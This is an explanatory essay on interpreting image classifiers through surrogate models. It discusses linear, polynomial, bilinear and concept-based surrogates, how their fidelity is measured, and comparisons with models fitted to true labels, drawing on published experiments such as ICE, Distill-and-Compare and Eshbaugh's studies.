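All these figures describe the network's behaviour on synthetic digits drawn from the Gaussian mixture. This is a fairly mild limitation for MNIST, because people find such digits hard to tell from real ones, but it would be serious for photographs. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated images matching the means and covariances of each CIFAR-10 class, and the results looked nothing like aeroplanes, cats or ships.

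Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network depends on the same patterns as the linear model. The linear model has a set of 784 weights for each of the ten digits, and together these sets define ten directions in the space of images, each a pattern of light and dark. Belrose and Rigg ranked the directions by importance and subtracted the part of every test image that lay along the top ones. With four directions removed, the network's accuracy was below 50%. With all ten removed, it was close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic models fell at about the same rate as the network's.

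This test is better evidence than a high R² because it changes the network's inputs. Ten random directions would contain on average only 1.3% of the pixel variance, so removing them would probably do little damage. However, the test does not show that the network uses the ten directions linearly, because removing a direction also disrupts every interaction that involves it.

The same test can be applied to the three-pixel network, where interactions account for half of the behaviour. Its linear surrogate has a single direction, x₁ − x₃, and removing it replaces both outer pixels with their average. The network then outputs 0.5 on the four images whose outer pixels differ, but gives its original answer on the other four. The digit network, by contrast, lost almost all of its accuracy, so any interactions it used for classification must also have depended heavily on the ten directions.

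### Networks become less linear during training

Evidence that CNNs start out nearly linear goes back at least to Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained a CNN with four convolutional layers on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with a linear classifier throughout training. The network's predictions carry some information about the true labels, and the researchers measured how much of that information is redundant once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

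Nakkiran and colleagues applied the measure at the point where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. The redundant share was 79% on MNIST, and 80% and 74% on two CIFAR-10 tasks. Because a high share could arise if both classifiers are often right, they also tried a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. Its share was 52% on MNIST, and 31% and 2% on the CIFAR-10 tasks. The early network therefore had much more in common with a linear model than their similar performance would explain. For the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, they trained the linear classifier on the network's labels, which made it a surrogate in the full sense.

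As training continued, the network retained what it shared with the linear classifier and added to it. An 18-layer ResNet eventually exceeded 90% accuracy on the task where the best linear classifier reached 58%, so most of what it learned was nonlinear. Nakkiran and colleagues compared this ResNet with CNNs of two, four and six layers trained on the ResNet's final labels. The CNNs accounted for 68%, 72% and 72% of the ResNet's early performance, against 20%, 31% and 40% for equally accurate random classifiers. They also warn that even the early network need not be linear, because its decision boundary can be highly curved away from the data even if a linear classifier agrees with it on the data.

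To study which image statistics a network uses, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a ResNet18 on artificial images that matched the mean and covariance of each CIFAR-10 class but had no other structure. For about the first 50 training steps, it did as well on real test images as a ResNet18 trained on real ones. This does not directly show that the early network was linear. Refinetti and colleagues found that a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary is always straight, also came to use more complex statistics as training went on.

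Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real images, then edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt V2, a modern CNN, assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% expected by chance. By the end of training, the networks they tested were much less sensitive to such edits, and on some data sets they assigned fewer edited images to the new class than expected by chance.

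A fully trained CNN rarely classifies the edited photographs as the new class, which is a reason to doubt that a quadratic surrogate would fit this CNN as well as it fits the digit network. The average of any quadratic function over a class depends only on that class's means and covariances. The edited images match the means and covariances of the new class, so if the CNN's logits were quadratic in the pixels, these images would get the same average logits as real images of that class. The CNN's rare classification of them as that class therefore suggests that it relies on interactions among three or more pixels. The evidence is indirect, because Belrose and colleagues measured classifications and not average logits.

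*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the order of interactions in CNNs directly, using ten randomly chosen patches of an image as inputs. It compares the network's outputs for all 1,024 choices of which patches to mask, then breaks these outputs down into contributions from combinations of patches. Before training, AlexNet and VGG networks had mostly medium-order interactions. Training first removed these and left mainly low-order ones, then gradually added higher-order ones. This later growth began around when the gap between training loss and test loss started to widen, a sign of overfitting.

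Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found a similar pattern in AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16. Just before overfitting began, higher-order interactions were weaker than lower-order ones. Further training added mostly medium-order interactions, which Cheng and colleagues associate with patterns that do not carry over to new images.

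These results don't imply that a well-trained CNN is nearly linear in its pixels. An interaction among pixels inside one patch counts as order one, even if it involves dozens of them, so an edge detector that fits within a patch would look linear by this measure. The effects are also measured relative to a masked version of one image, so they resemble the version of the three-pixel formula that starts from an all-dark image more than a global linear fit. The results are more relevant to local surrogates that use patches as features, such as LIME.

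*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* describes images as sums of waves to separate simple statistics from complex ones. In translation-invariant images, the strengths of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only their alignment contains more complex statistics. The paper finds that networks learn to use the strengths first and the alignment later.

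Networks do not always learn simple patterns first. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but the relationship reversed for a ResNet trained on images with the Adam training algorithm. The paper did not define simplicity as linearity, so the result is only loosely comparable. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) altered data so that low-order statistics no longer revealed the class. This made learning harder, but in some cases networks eventually used higher-order statistics instead. It is still uncertain why networks usually learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, suggests that they may favour frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data.

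### Polynomial surrogates and bilinear networks

Adding interaction terms to the surrogate lets it capture interactions between pixels, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. A quadratic model of the three-pixel network has an R² of 1, and its coefficients show that the middle pixel interacts with both neighbours. In general, a polynomial of degree Q in p inputs has (p + Q)!/(p! Q!) terms. For a 784-pixel digit, this is 308,505 terms at degree two and about 81 million at degree three. For a 224×224 colour image, it is 11.3 billion at degree two. Few people could read even the smallest of these models term by term, so the models need a further summary.

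*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) constructs a polynomial from a trained network's weights instead of fitting one to its outputs. It replaces each activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series and combines the results layer by layer. The degrees multiply across layers, so quadratic expansions in three layers give a polynomial of degree eight. The method is for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The paper applies it to tabular data with far fewer inputs than an image has.

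Another approach is to build a network with quadratic layers. Instead of using a ReLU, a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, do this in a CNN by running two filters over the image and multiplying their responses at each position. Such a layer could reproduce the three-pixel network exactly on its eight images. One filter would output the left pixel of each pair, the other would output 1 minus the right pixel, and the sum of their products over both positions would be x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₃).

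Anyone with the weights of a bilinear layer can write down its interactions without choosing an input distribution or fitting anything. If a and b are the two filter responses, then

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

Each output channel is therefore the squared response of one combined filter minus the squared response of another, ignoring any constants added to the responses. For a weighted combination of channels, the interactions form a symmetric matrix Q, and the output at each position is xᵀQx, where x is the input patch under the filters. The eigenvectors of Q, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters, turn this output into a sum of squared filter responses, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses the same decomposition for fully connected layers, and notes that keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues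 gives the best approximation to Q possible with that many eigenvectors. These eigenvectors can therefore summarize a very large set of interactions.

Oozeer and colleagues trained bilinear CNNs to play four simple video games, and the networks did as well as similar ReLU networks, occasionally better. For one game, in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese, they examined the eigenfilters that contributed most to detecting the cheese at one position. The main positive eigenfilter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other parts of the maze, and the main negative one reduced those other responses without cancelling the response to the cheese.

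Only one layer at a time can be read this way. Stacking two bilinear layers produces a polynomial of degree four, and stacking three produces one of degree eight. The game-playing networks stack layers and also use max pooling, so no single quadratic form connects their pixels to their actions. Bilinear layers also don't explain an existing ReLU network, because the bilinear version is a different network, trained separately.

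## Does the linear model describe the network or the data?

A linear surrogate is fitted to the network's outputs, so its weights describe the network. But the network learned to produce those outputs from labelled data, and a linear model fitted directly to the labels may end up with the same weights. In that case, the surrogate's weights show nothing specific to the network, because they could have been obtained by ordinary regression without it.

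### When the two fits are equal

Let y be the true outcome for an input x, and let m(x) be the average outcome over all cases with that input. The two can differ, since two patients with identical records may have different medical bills. By the least-squares formula, plain regression on the data has the weights Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y). The difference y − m(x) averages zero at every input, so it has zero covariance with every feature, and therefore

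Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y) = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, m(x)).

The linear model that best fits the individual outcomes also best fits the average outcome for each input. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states this as a theorem, and Buja and colleagues use it to interpret regression weights when the true relationship is curved.

Now suppose a network has learned the average outcome for each input, so that f(x) = m(x). The right-hand side is then the formula for the surrogate's weights, and the two linear models are identical. For a network that makes errors, subtracting one formula from the other gives

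surrogate weights − regression weights = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x) − y).

The right-hand side is the set of weights we would get by fitting a linear model to the network's error. So the surrogate differs from plain regression only if that error tends to rise or fall with the inputs.

Even a very bad network can meet this condition. The three-pixel network from the previous section outputs 1 if a 0 comes directly after a 1. If the true labels follow the same rule, that network is always right. A second network, which gives the answer the first would give if the middle pixel were flipped, is wrong on the four images whose outer pixels match, so its accuracy is no better than chance. But flipping the middle pixel only reverses the sign of the two interactions, which the linear fit ignores. Both networks therefore have the surrogate 1/2 + (x₁ − x₃)/2 with an R² of 0.5, and neither the weights nor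 the fidelity can distinguish them. Plain regression on the labels also gives the same model.

Equal weights show that a network's error has no linear trend, but they don't distinguish the network from others for which this is true. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a debate over whether explanations should concern only the model or also the process that generated the data. It favours understanding the data first, because this can reveal where explanations of the model and the process differ.

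### What the equality requires

The two fits must use the same loss on the same scale. A classifier that has learned the average of a 0/1 label outputs the correct probability, so the equality holds when the surrogate is fitted to its probabilities by least squares, but it generally fails when the surrogate is fitted to its logits. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the true probabilities of a class are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99. A perfect network has logits of 0, 0 and 4.6, and a least-squares fit to them has a slope of 2.3. Logistic regression, the usual linear model of a logit, has a slope of only 1.25 when fitted to a large sample of the true labels. The network's probabilities are correct, so the difference comes entirely from the loss. Fitting logistic regression to those probabilities removes the difference.

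Both fits must also use the same inputs, because the best linear weights for a nonlinear function depend on the input distribution. A surrogate fitted to noise images can therefore differ from a regression on labelled photographs even if the network makes no errors.

The features must also be calculated from the network's input, whether they are pixels, patches or something else. If the regression includes a feature the network never received, the network's error may vary with that feature, and the weights can then differ.

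Finally, the equality holds for large samples. In small ones the surrogate may predict better, because a network's output can be less noisy than a single label. *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation* (2019) found that decision trees trained on a black-box model's predictions of how people travel did significantly better than a benchmark decision tree. A network that has memorised its training labels reproduces them on the training images, so a surrogate fitted to its outputs there is the same as one fitted to the labels themselves, however badly the network does on other images. Fitting the surrogate to new images avoids this.

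### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh compared three models on each of several data sets: a linear regression on the true outcomes, a neural network, and a linear surrogate of the network. The networks were small and fully connected, with one or two hidden layers. Eshbaugh calls the surrogate's fidelity the linearity score and defines it as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the best linear approximation to the network f. This is the surrogate's R² against the network. The other columns below give each model's R² against the true outcomes.

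| Data | Linearity score | Plain regression | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The first row is the symmetric curve whose slopes cancel out. Plain regression failed on it as badly as the surrogate did, which is what the equality predicts.

The second row is more surprising because the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted insurance costs less accurately than plain regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over plain regression comes from nonlinear parts of its function, which the surrogate cannot reproduce. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than plain regression, which is also linear and can't capture those parts either.

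### What the insurance result implies

Let ℓ(x) be the output of the plain regression, and suppose that ℓ and g are both the best linear fits on one common population. The regression's residual, y − ℓ(x), then has a mean of zero and no covariance with any input. It is therefore also uncorrelated with ℓ(x) − g(x), which is a linear function of the inputs, and the squared errors add up:

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(y − ℓ(x))²] + E[(ℓ(x) − g(x))²].

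Dividing by the variance of y shows that the gap in R², 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, is the average squared distance between the two linear models as a share of that variance. The difference between the models, g − ℓ, is the best linear fit to the network's error. On a common population, the gap can therefore arise only if the network's error varies with the inputs or includes a constant offset. Nonlinear behaviour that the network learned correctly does not contribute to the gap.

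This explanation is hard to accept because the gap is so large. The network's R² is 0.87, so its squared error is 0.13 of the outcome variance. A linear function of the inputs would have to account for 0.11 of that 0.13, or about 85% (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 74% to 96%). Subtracting that function from the network's output would raise its R² to about 0.98. A ReLU network can easily represent this correction, and training would normally find most of it. It seems more likely that at least one of the two linear models was not the best fit on the population used to score them, perhaps because the samples were small.

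The linearity score of 0.92 is less informative than it looks, because someone who knew only how accurately the regression and the network predicted costs could have expected a score of about this size. If a network has learned the average outcome for each input exactly, its surrogate is the same model as the plain regression. The linearity score divides the variance of that model's output by the variance of the network's output, while the regression's R² divides it by the variance of the true outcomes. The linearity score then equals the regression's R² divided by the network's R². Here that would be 0.78/0.87 = 0.90, close to the reported score.

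If the gap comes from the network's error, the surrogate is more useful for studying the network than one that matched plain regression. The differences between the surrogate's weights and the regression's would show which inputs the network tends to give too much or too little weight.

### Housing prices under distribution shift

In a third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10% as well. Eshbaugh's April 2026 poster gives the full results. The errors are root-mean-square errors against the true house values.

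| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The linearity score was almost the same in the middle and highest groups, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle group and more accurate than the network in the highest. Eshbaugh concludes that fidelity does not indicate which of the two models will be more accurate after a shift, and the table supports this.

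The table has no row for a linear regression trained on true house values, so it does not show whether the surrogate's success in the highest group had anything to do with the network. A linear model keeps the same slopes outside its training range, and this may have predicted the values of expensive homes better than the network did. If a regression trained on the middle group's true values also had an error of about 0.84 in the highest group, the reversal would reflect the advantage of a linear model on these data.

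### Comparing with a model of the true labels

The most direct control is to fit the same kind of simple model to the true labels and compare it with the surrogate. Fitting a linear model to the network's error gives the difference in weights, and refitting on resampled images shows how much of that difference is due to chance. If neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, it is safer to compare the two models' outputs too, since very different weights can give almost identical outputs.

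In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used this control to audit risk scores rather than CNNs. For each score, they trained one model to imitate it and another of the same type, on the same cases, to predict the true outcome. These models have a curve for each feature instead of a weight, and they can also include terms for pairs of features. If a score was not on the same scale as the outcomes, they first transformed it to make the two models comparable. They also calculated confidence intervals for the differences between the two models.

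Their clearest result came from a Chicago police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, but the police had said that the score used only eight. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model of the true outcomes gave importance to the unused features, so a regression on the data alone would have misrepresented what the score depended on.

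The results for COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, were harder to interpret. The surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences but differed on race, gender and the youngest and oldest defendants. For example, the surrogate assigned women a higher risk than the outcomes justified. But none of the surrogates Tan and colleagues tried, including a random forest, had a typical error below about 2 points on the 10-point scale.

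They suspected that COMPAS used information missing from their data, and tested for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was weak but clearly positive for COMPAS (95% interval 0.10 to 0.13) and close to zero for the other three scores. The differences between the two COMPAS models may therefore partly reflect the missing information.

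A similar comparison can show how much fidelity a simple model achieves without using the complex model's outputs. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) fitted one decision tree to a random forest's predictions and another of the same type to the true outcomes. Across three simulated classification tasks, these two trees had the best average ranks for matching the forest on new cases. In one task, recognising digits from noisy data, the tree fitted to the true outcomes matched the forest better than any other method, including those designed to explain forests. But in the simulations with numerical outcomes, it was one of the poorer matches. A surrogate's fidelity is therefore easier to interpret when compared with that of a model trained only on the data.

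### Cases where the network is wrong

On images the network classifies correctly, a surrogate trained on the network's labels and a model trained on the true labels have the same target. Any systematic difference between the two must come from the images the network misclassifies, so these are the best place to look for evidence about the network itself.

In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results, which involve two classes, the accuracies of the network and the tree, together with the rate at which they agreed, imply that the tree repeated about 90% of the network's errors. This may not show that the tree captured something specific to the network, because some patients are hard for any model to classify, and a tree trained on the true labels might repeat many of the same errors. A more informative measure is how many more of the network's errors the tree trained to imitate it repeats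 than the tree trained on the true labels does.

### Networks trained on altered labels

Another control keeps the same images but shuffles their labels at random before the network is trained. The labels then have no relationship to the images, so with enough data the weights of a linear regression fitted directly to the labels approach zero. If a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs on new images still has weights clearly different from zero, they must come from the network and its training. Some will reflect coincidences in one particular shuffle, and repeating the experiment with several shuffles can separate these from any lasting tendency of the network.

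Labelling data with a known rule is a simpler version of this control. Tan and colleagues labelled 126,457 police stops in New York using a formula that gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Their surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the formula is linear in those features. A rule that a network learns only approximately would be harder to recover.

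*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for such networks. In its demonstration, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the internal activity of an untrained language model. For a linear surrogate, a random network is a fairly weak test, because it was never trained to match the labels and its surrogate will probably look nothing like a regression on the data. A second network with a different architecture and similar accuracy is a harder test. If the surrogates of both networks have the same weights as a regression on the data, those weights can't explain how the networks differ.

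## What changes when the inputs are concepts instead of pixels?

A surrogate can be linear in its inputs and still match a nonlinear network, as long as the inputs are themselves nonlinear functions of the image. This is why a linear model on summed filter responses could reproduce the three-pixel network exactly. The general form is

g(x) = b + w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x),

where each c(x) is a feature computed from the image, such as a score for how strongly an ear appears anywhere in it. The weights keep the simple meaning they have in any linear model.

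The main objection to this approach is that it shifts the difficulty from explaining the network to explaining the features. In the extreme case, a surrogate whose only feature is the network's own logit, with a weight of 1, has an R² of 1 but explains nothing. High fidelity is therefore useful only if people can understand the features without first understanding the network.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and focuses on those that could label an image or part of one, such as "rainy", "leg" or "striped". Researchers either choose the concepts in advance and train detectors on labelled examples, or look for recurring patterns in the network's activations and name them afterwards.

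### Scores for named parts

In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) first trained separate CNNs to recognise birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep, using a method that pushes each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to one animal part. They then looked at where each filter responded and gave it a name. The feature yᵢ is the total response of filter i across all positions, so it doesn't matter where in the image the part appears. Their AlexNet had 256 such filters, and each of their three VGG networks had 512.

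The surrogate, which they call the explainer, approximates the network's score ŷ for an image I as

ŷ ≈ α₁(I)y₁ + α₂(I)y₂ + … + αₙ(I)yₙ + b.

Each product αᵢ(I)yᵢ is one filter's contribution to the score, and the contributions of all the filters named "ear" add up to the contribution of the ears.

These weights depend on the image, unlike those of an ordinary linear model. In Chen and colleagues' example, a network relies mainly on the head to recognise a standing bird but gives more weight to the wings when the bird is flying. A second network, a 152-layer ResNet, computes the weights from the activations of the first network's top convolutional layer. Training minimises the distillation loss (ŷ − Σαᵢyᵢ − b)² and uses no true labels.

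### Why the explainer settles on a few concepts

When Chen and colleagues trained the explainer on this loss alone, it tended to rely on very few filters and ignore most others that responded strongly. They call this bias-interpreting. It can happen because the loss only constrains the sum of the contributions. Suppose an image has a head score of 2 and a wing score of 1, the network's score is 4, and b is 0. Head and wing weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 2, or 0 and 4 all fit perfectly.

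If the weights were fixed, a second image could determine them. For example, if it had a head score of 1, a wing score of 3 and a network score of 7, only weights of 1 and 2 would fit both images. But when the weights can change with the image, every image has its own set of solutions. A single part score would then be enough to match the network on every image, as long as that score is never zero.

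Chen and colleagues used information from inside the network to choose between these solutions. For each image, they computed the gradient of the network's score with respect to each filter's activations, summed it over all positions, and replaced negative totals with zero. This gives a rough weight for each filter, called a prior. An extra loss term penalises the explainer when the relative sizes of its weights differ from the prior. The term's strength is β/√t, where β is a constant and t is the number of passes through the training data, so it has the most influence early in training.

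The table compares explainers trained with and without the prior. The deviation is the average gap between the explainer's score and the network's, divided by the range of the network's scores. The entropy is higher when contributions are spread over more filters.

| Network | Deviation without prior | Deviation with prior | Entropy without prior | Entropy with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.050 | 0.046 | 3.84 | 5.14 |
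| VGG-M | 0.044 | 0.039 | 5.02 | 5.81 |
| VGG-S | 0.045 | 0.039 | 4.08 | 5.83 |
| VGG-16 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 4.39 | 5.93 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, the AlexNet figures correspond to about 47 and 170 equally important filters. The two explainers' explanations of the network are therefore very different, but their deviations are almost the same, so fidelity could not have shown which explanation to prefer. With the prior, the explainers also classified animals about as well as the networks did (92.6% against 93.9% for AlexNet, and 95.6% against 95.4% for VGG-16), although Chen and colleagues chose the explainers' decision thresholds to maximise accuracy.

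A network might depend on only a few filters, so higher entropy alone does not make an explanation better. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on the dog networks. They removed all the activations of the filters for one part at a time and measured the change in the network's score. They then scaled the changes to add up to the full score and compared them with the contributions the explainer assigned to the parts. The prior reduced the average error from 16.4% to 8.9% of the network's average score. For the eyes, the error fell from 39.9% to 18.1%.

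This test favours the prior somewhat, since gradients and removals both measure how the score responds to a filter. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) also point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting activations to zero to remove a concept may not remove it completely, and may affect other concepts. Removal can also create combinations of activations that never occur with real images, and the network's response to these may be meaningless.

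### Is it still a simple model?

The explainer is more a method for dividing each of the network's scores among parts than a simple model of the network. The ResNet that computes the weights is deeper than any of the networks it helps to explain. A person can read the sum for one image but can't work out what the weights will be for the next. Even for a single image, αᵢ is not the effect of raising yᵢ by one, because that would also change the activations the ResNet uses to compute all the weights.

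The flexible weights also make the residual harder to interpret. A flexible enough ResNet could reproduce almost any score from almost any concept, so the residual depends partly on how well the ResNet has learned. Chen and colleagues, however, treat it as the part of the network's behaviour that the concepts cannot express.

It would be useful to compare this surrogate with one that has fixed weights and is fitted to the same part scores. Chen and colleagues noticed that their explanations were similar across images, which suggests that fixed weights might work nearly as well. If so, the ResNet would be unnecessary, and the surrogate would be an ordinary linear model that anyone could read.

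### Missing, overloaded and misnamed concepts

A set of concepts may leave out something the network uses. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to predict 40 facial attributes in celebrity photographs. They then explained its score for one attribute using its scores for the other 39. For "male", the explainer was right 97.7% of the time and the network 98.7%. For "attractive", the figures were 74.9% and 81.5%, so the other attributes probably miss some of what the network uses to predict attractiveness. The match generally got worse with smaller random subsets of the attributes.

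A concept score may carry more information than its name suggests. In one of the explanations, a negative score for "goatee" contributed positively to "attractive". Both scores come from the same internal activations, and the goatee score may also reflect the person's sex or age. A surrogate can use this extra information, but a reader would attribute its effect to goatees and might conclude that the network prefers faces without them. One way to check is to replace the score with a human annotator's yes-or-no label and refit the surrogate. If fidelity hardly changes, the extra information was not important. A large drop is harder to interpret, since a yes-or-no label also discards how pronounced the goatee is.

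The name a person gives a filter can also be wrong. A filter that responds to ears in every image the person inspects might respond to any dark triangle, and the person would discover the mistake only from images of dark triangles that are not ears.

The best reply to these objections is that researchers can test a concept separately from the surrogate that uses it. For example, they can measure a detector's accuracy on labelled images before relying on the concept's weight in the surrogate. This divides the difficulty into smaller questions but doesn't remove it. Schwalbe describes the accuracy of a detector that reads a layer's activations as a measure of how well the layer represents the concept. But even a perfect detector shows only that the layer contains the information, not that the network's score depends on it.

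### Directions inside the network

Choosing concepts in advance requires labelled examples and risks missing whatever nobody thought of. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, instead extract concepts from the network's activations. Their method, ICE, starts by running many images of one class through the CNN and recording the output of the last convolutional layer. At each position in an image, this output is a list of non-negative numbers, one per channel. ICE stacks these lists into a large matrix V and approximates it as

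V = SP + U,

where S and P contain no negative numbers and U is the error, which the method makes as small as possible. Each row of P is a direction, meaning a combination of channels that often respond together. S records how strongly each direction is present at each position. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. To show what a direction represents, ICE finds the images in which it is strongest and highlights the relevant areas.

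In many CNNs, the only steps after this layer are to average each channel over all positions and take a weighted sum. If W holds the weights for one class, its logit is

average(S)PW + average(U)W + b.

Each concept's weight is an entry of PW, and it is exact and the same for every image. At earlier layers, the weights can only be average slopes because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

Suppose a network has four channels with class weights of 1, 0, 2 and 50, and ICE has found the directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their concept weights are 1 and 2. An image with average activations of (2, 3, 1, 0) contains the first direction with strength 2 and the second with strength 1, so the concepts contribute 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which is the network's score if b is 0. If the fourth channel's activation were 0.1 instead of 0, the concept scores would stay the same and the error in the activations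 would be tiny, but the network's score would rise to 9. The term containing U, which has no name or picture, would contribute 5 of that 9.

*FACE* (2025) warns that concepts found by factorising a network's activations can look meaningful without capturing what the network relies on. This can happen because the factorisation is fitted to reproduce the activations, regardless of how much each one matters for the classification. *FACE* therefore adds a penalty for any difference between the network's class probabilities before and after the factorisation.

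Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. They showed participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. They compared ICE's factorisation with clustering, which groups similar activations, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation and allows negative values.

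| Network and images | Factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing. Factorisation's advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA had the highest fidelity of the three methods but the lowest recognition scores, so choosing concepts by fidelity alone would have favoured the ones people found hardest to recognise. Recognition is also a weaker requirement than correct naming, because people can match two sets of pictures without knowing which of their shared properties the network responds to.

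### How well do these concepts reproduce the network?

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the concepts and passed them through the network's own final layer. Kumar and Ahuja object that a person reading the explanation sees only concept scores and weights and can't perform this reconstruction in their head. They also show that the test doesn't use the weights. When they replaced the weights of a perfect explanation with random numbers, the test still gave a perfect result.

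Kumar and Ahuja's alternative multiplies each concept score by its stated weight, adds the products, and compares the sum with the network's output for every class. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects, using five concepts per class. The ICE surrogate chose the same class as the network for 98.9% of images, but the average difference between their probabilities was 0.628, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The two can rank the same class first even when the surrogate gives it a probability of 0.3 and the network gives it 0.95.

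The best of the seven methods Kumar and Ahuja tested was a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the activations using only a few active features at a time. Even its difference was 0.195. They suggest two reasons for these poor results. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on images of other classes. Some methods also depend on a leftover term, like the one containing U, that can't be shown to the reader of an explanation.

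The two tests also gave different results on whether more concepts help. Zhang and colleagues found that fidelity rose as they increased the number from 5 to 50, while Kumar and Ahuja found that extra concepts made little difference to ICE or made it worse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because more concepts allow a better reconstruction of the activations but don't guarantee a better weighted sum for every class.

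In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) blame the factorisation itself. They argue that a product of two matrices is too simple to represent the activations of networks that distinguish very similar classes, and that its results vary from run to run because it starts from random values. Their method instead uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them nonlinearly. They also measure how consistent the explanations are, in addition to their fidelity. A nonlinear reconstruction may well preserve more information, but a concept then no longer has a fixed weight in the class score. By Kumar and Ahuja's argument, a more complex step between the concepts and the output still leaves people unable to see how the concepts lead to the prediction.

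### Wavelets chosen with a network's help

A wavelet is a short wave-like pattern that can be stretched and moved along a signal or across an image. Its coefficient at each position and scale measures how closely the signal matches the pattern there. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the original values, so a linear model that uses all of them is equivalent to a linear model on the pixels. A surrogate can capture more only if it applies a nonlinear step after computing the coefficients, such as keeping only the largest ones.

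Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, use a trained network to choose the shape of the wavelet. Their loss has three parts. The first penalises errors in reconstructing the signal from its wavelet coefficients. The second keeps the wavelet valid and the number of large coefficients small. The third sums the absolute gradients of the network's output with respect to the coefficients, which favours a wavelet that lets a few coefficients account for the network's behaviour.

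Ha and colleagues applied the method to cosmology. A ResNet-18 learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of how mass is distributed across the sky. They derived a wavelet from this network and cut the wavelet's filters down to 3×3 pixels. They applied the filters to every peak in a map and made a histogram of the responses. To estimate the density for a new map, they compared its histogram with the average histogram for each of ten simulated universes and chose the closest.

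| Method | Error (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|
| Peak counting with the learned wavelet | 1.029 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.156 |
| Peak counting with Roberts cross filters | 1.259 |
| Peak counting with a Laplace filter | 1.369 |
| Peak counting with a standard wavelet | 1.569 |

The much simpler method was more accurate than the network, but this is not evidence of its fidelity to the network. Ha and colleagues fitted the final predictor to the true densities rather than the network's outputs, so it isn't strictly a surrogate. It also isn't linear. It probably had an advantage in accuracy because it could only choose among the ten densities used in the simulations, while the network could output any number.

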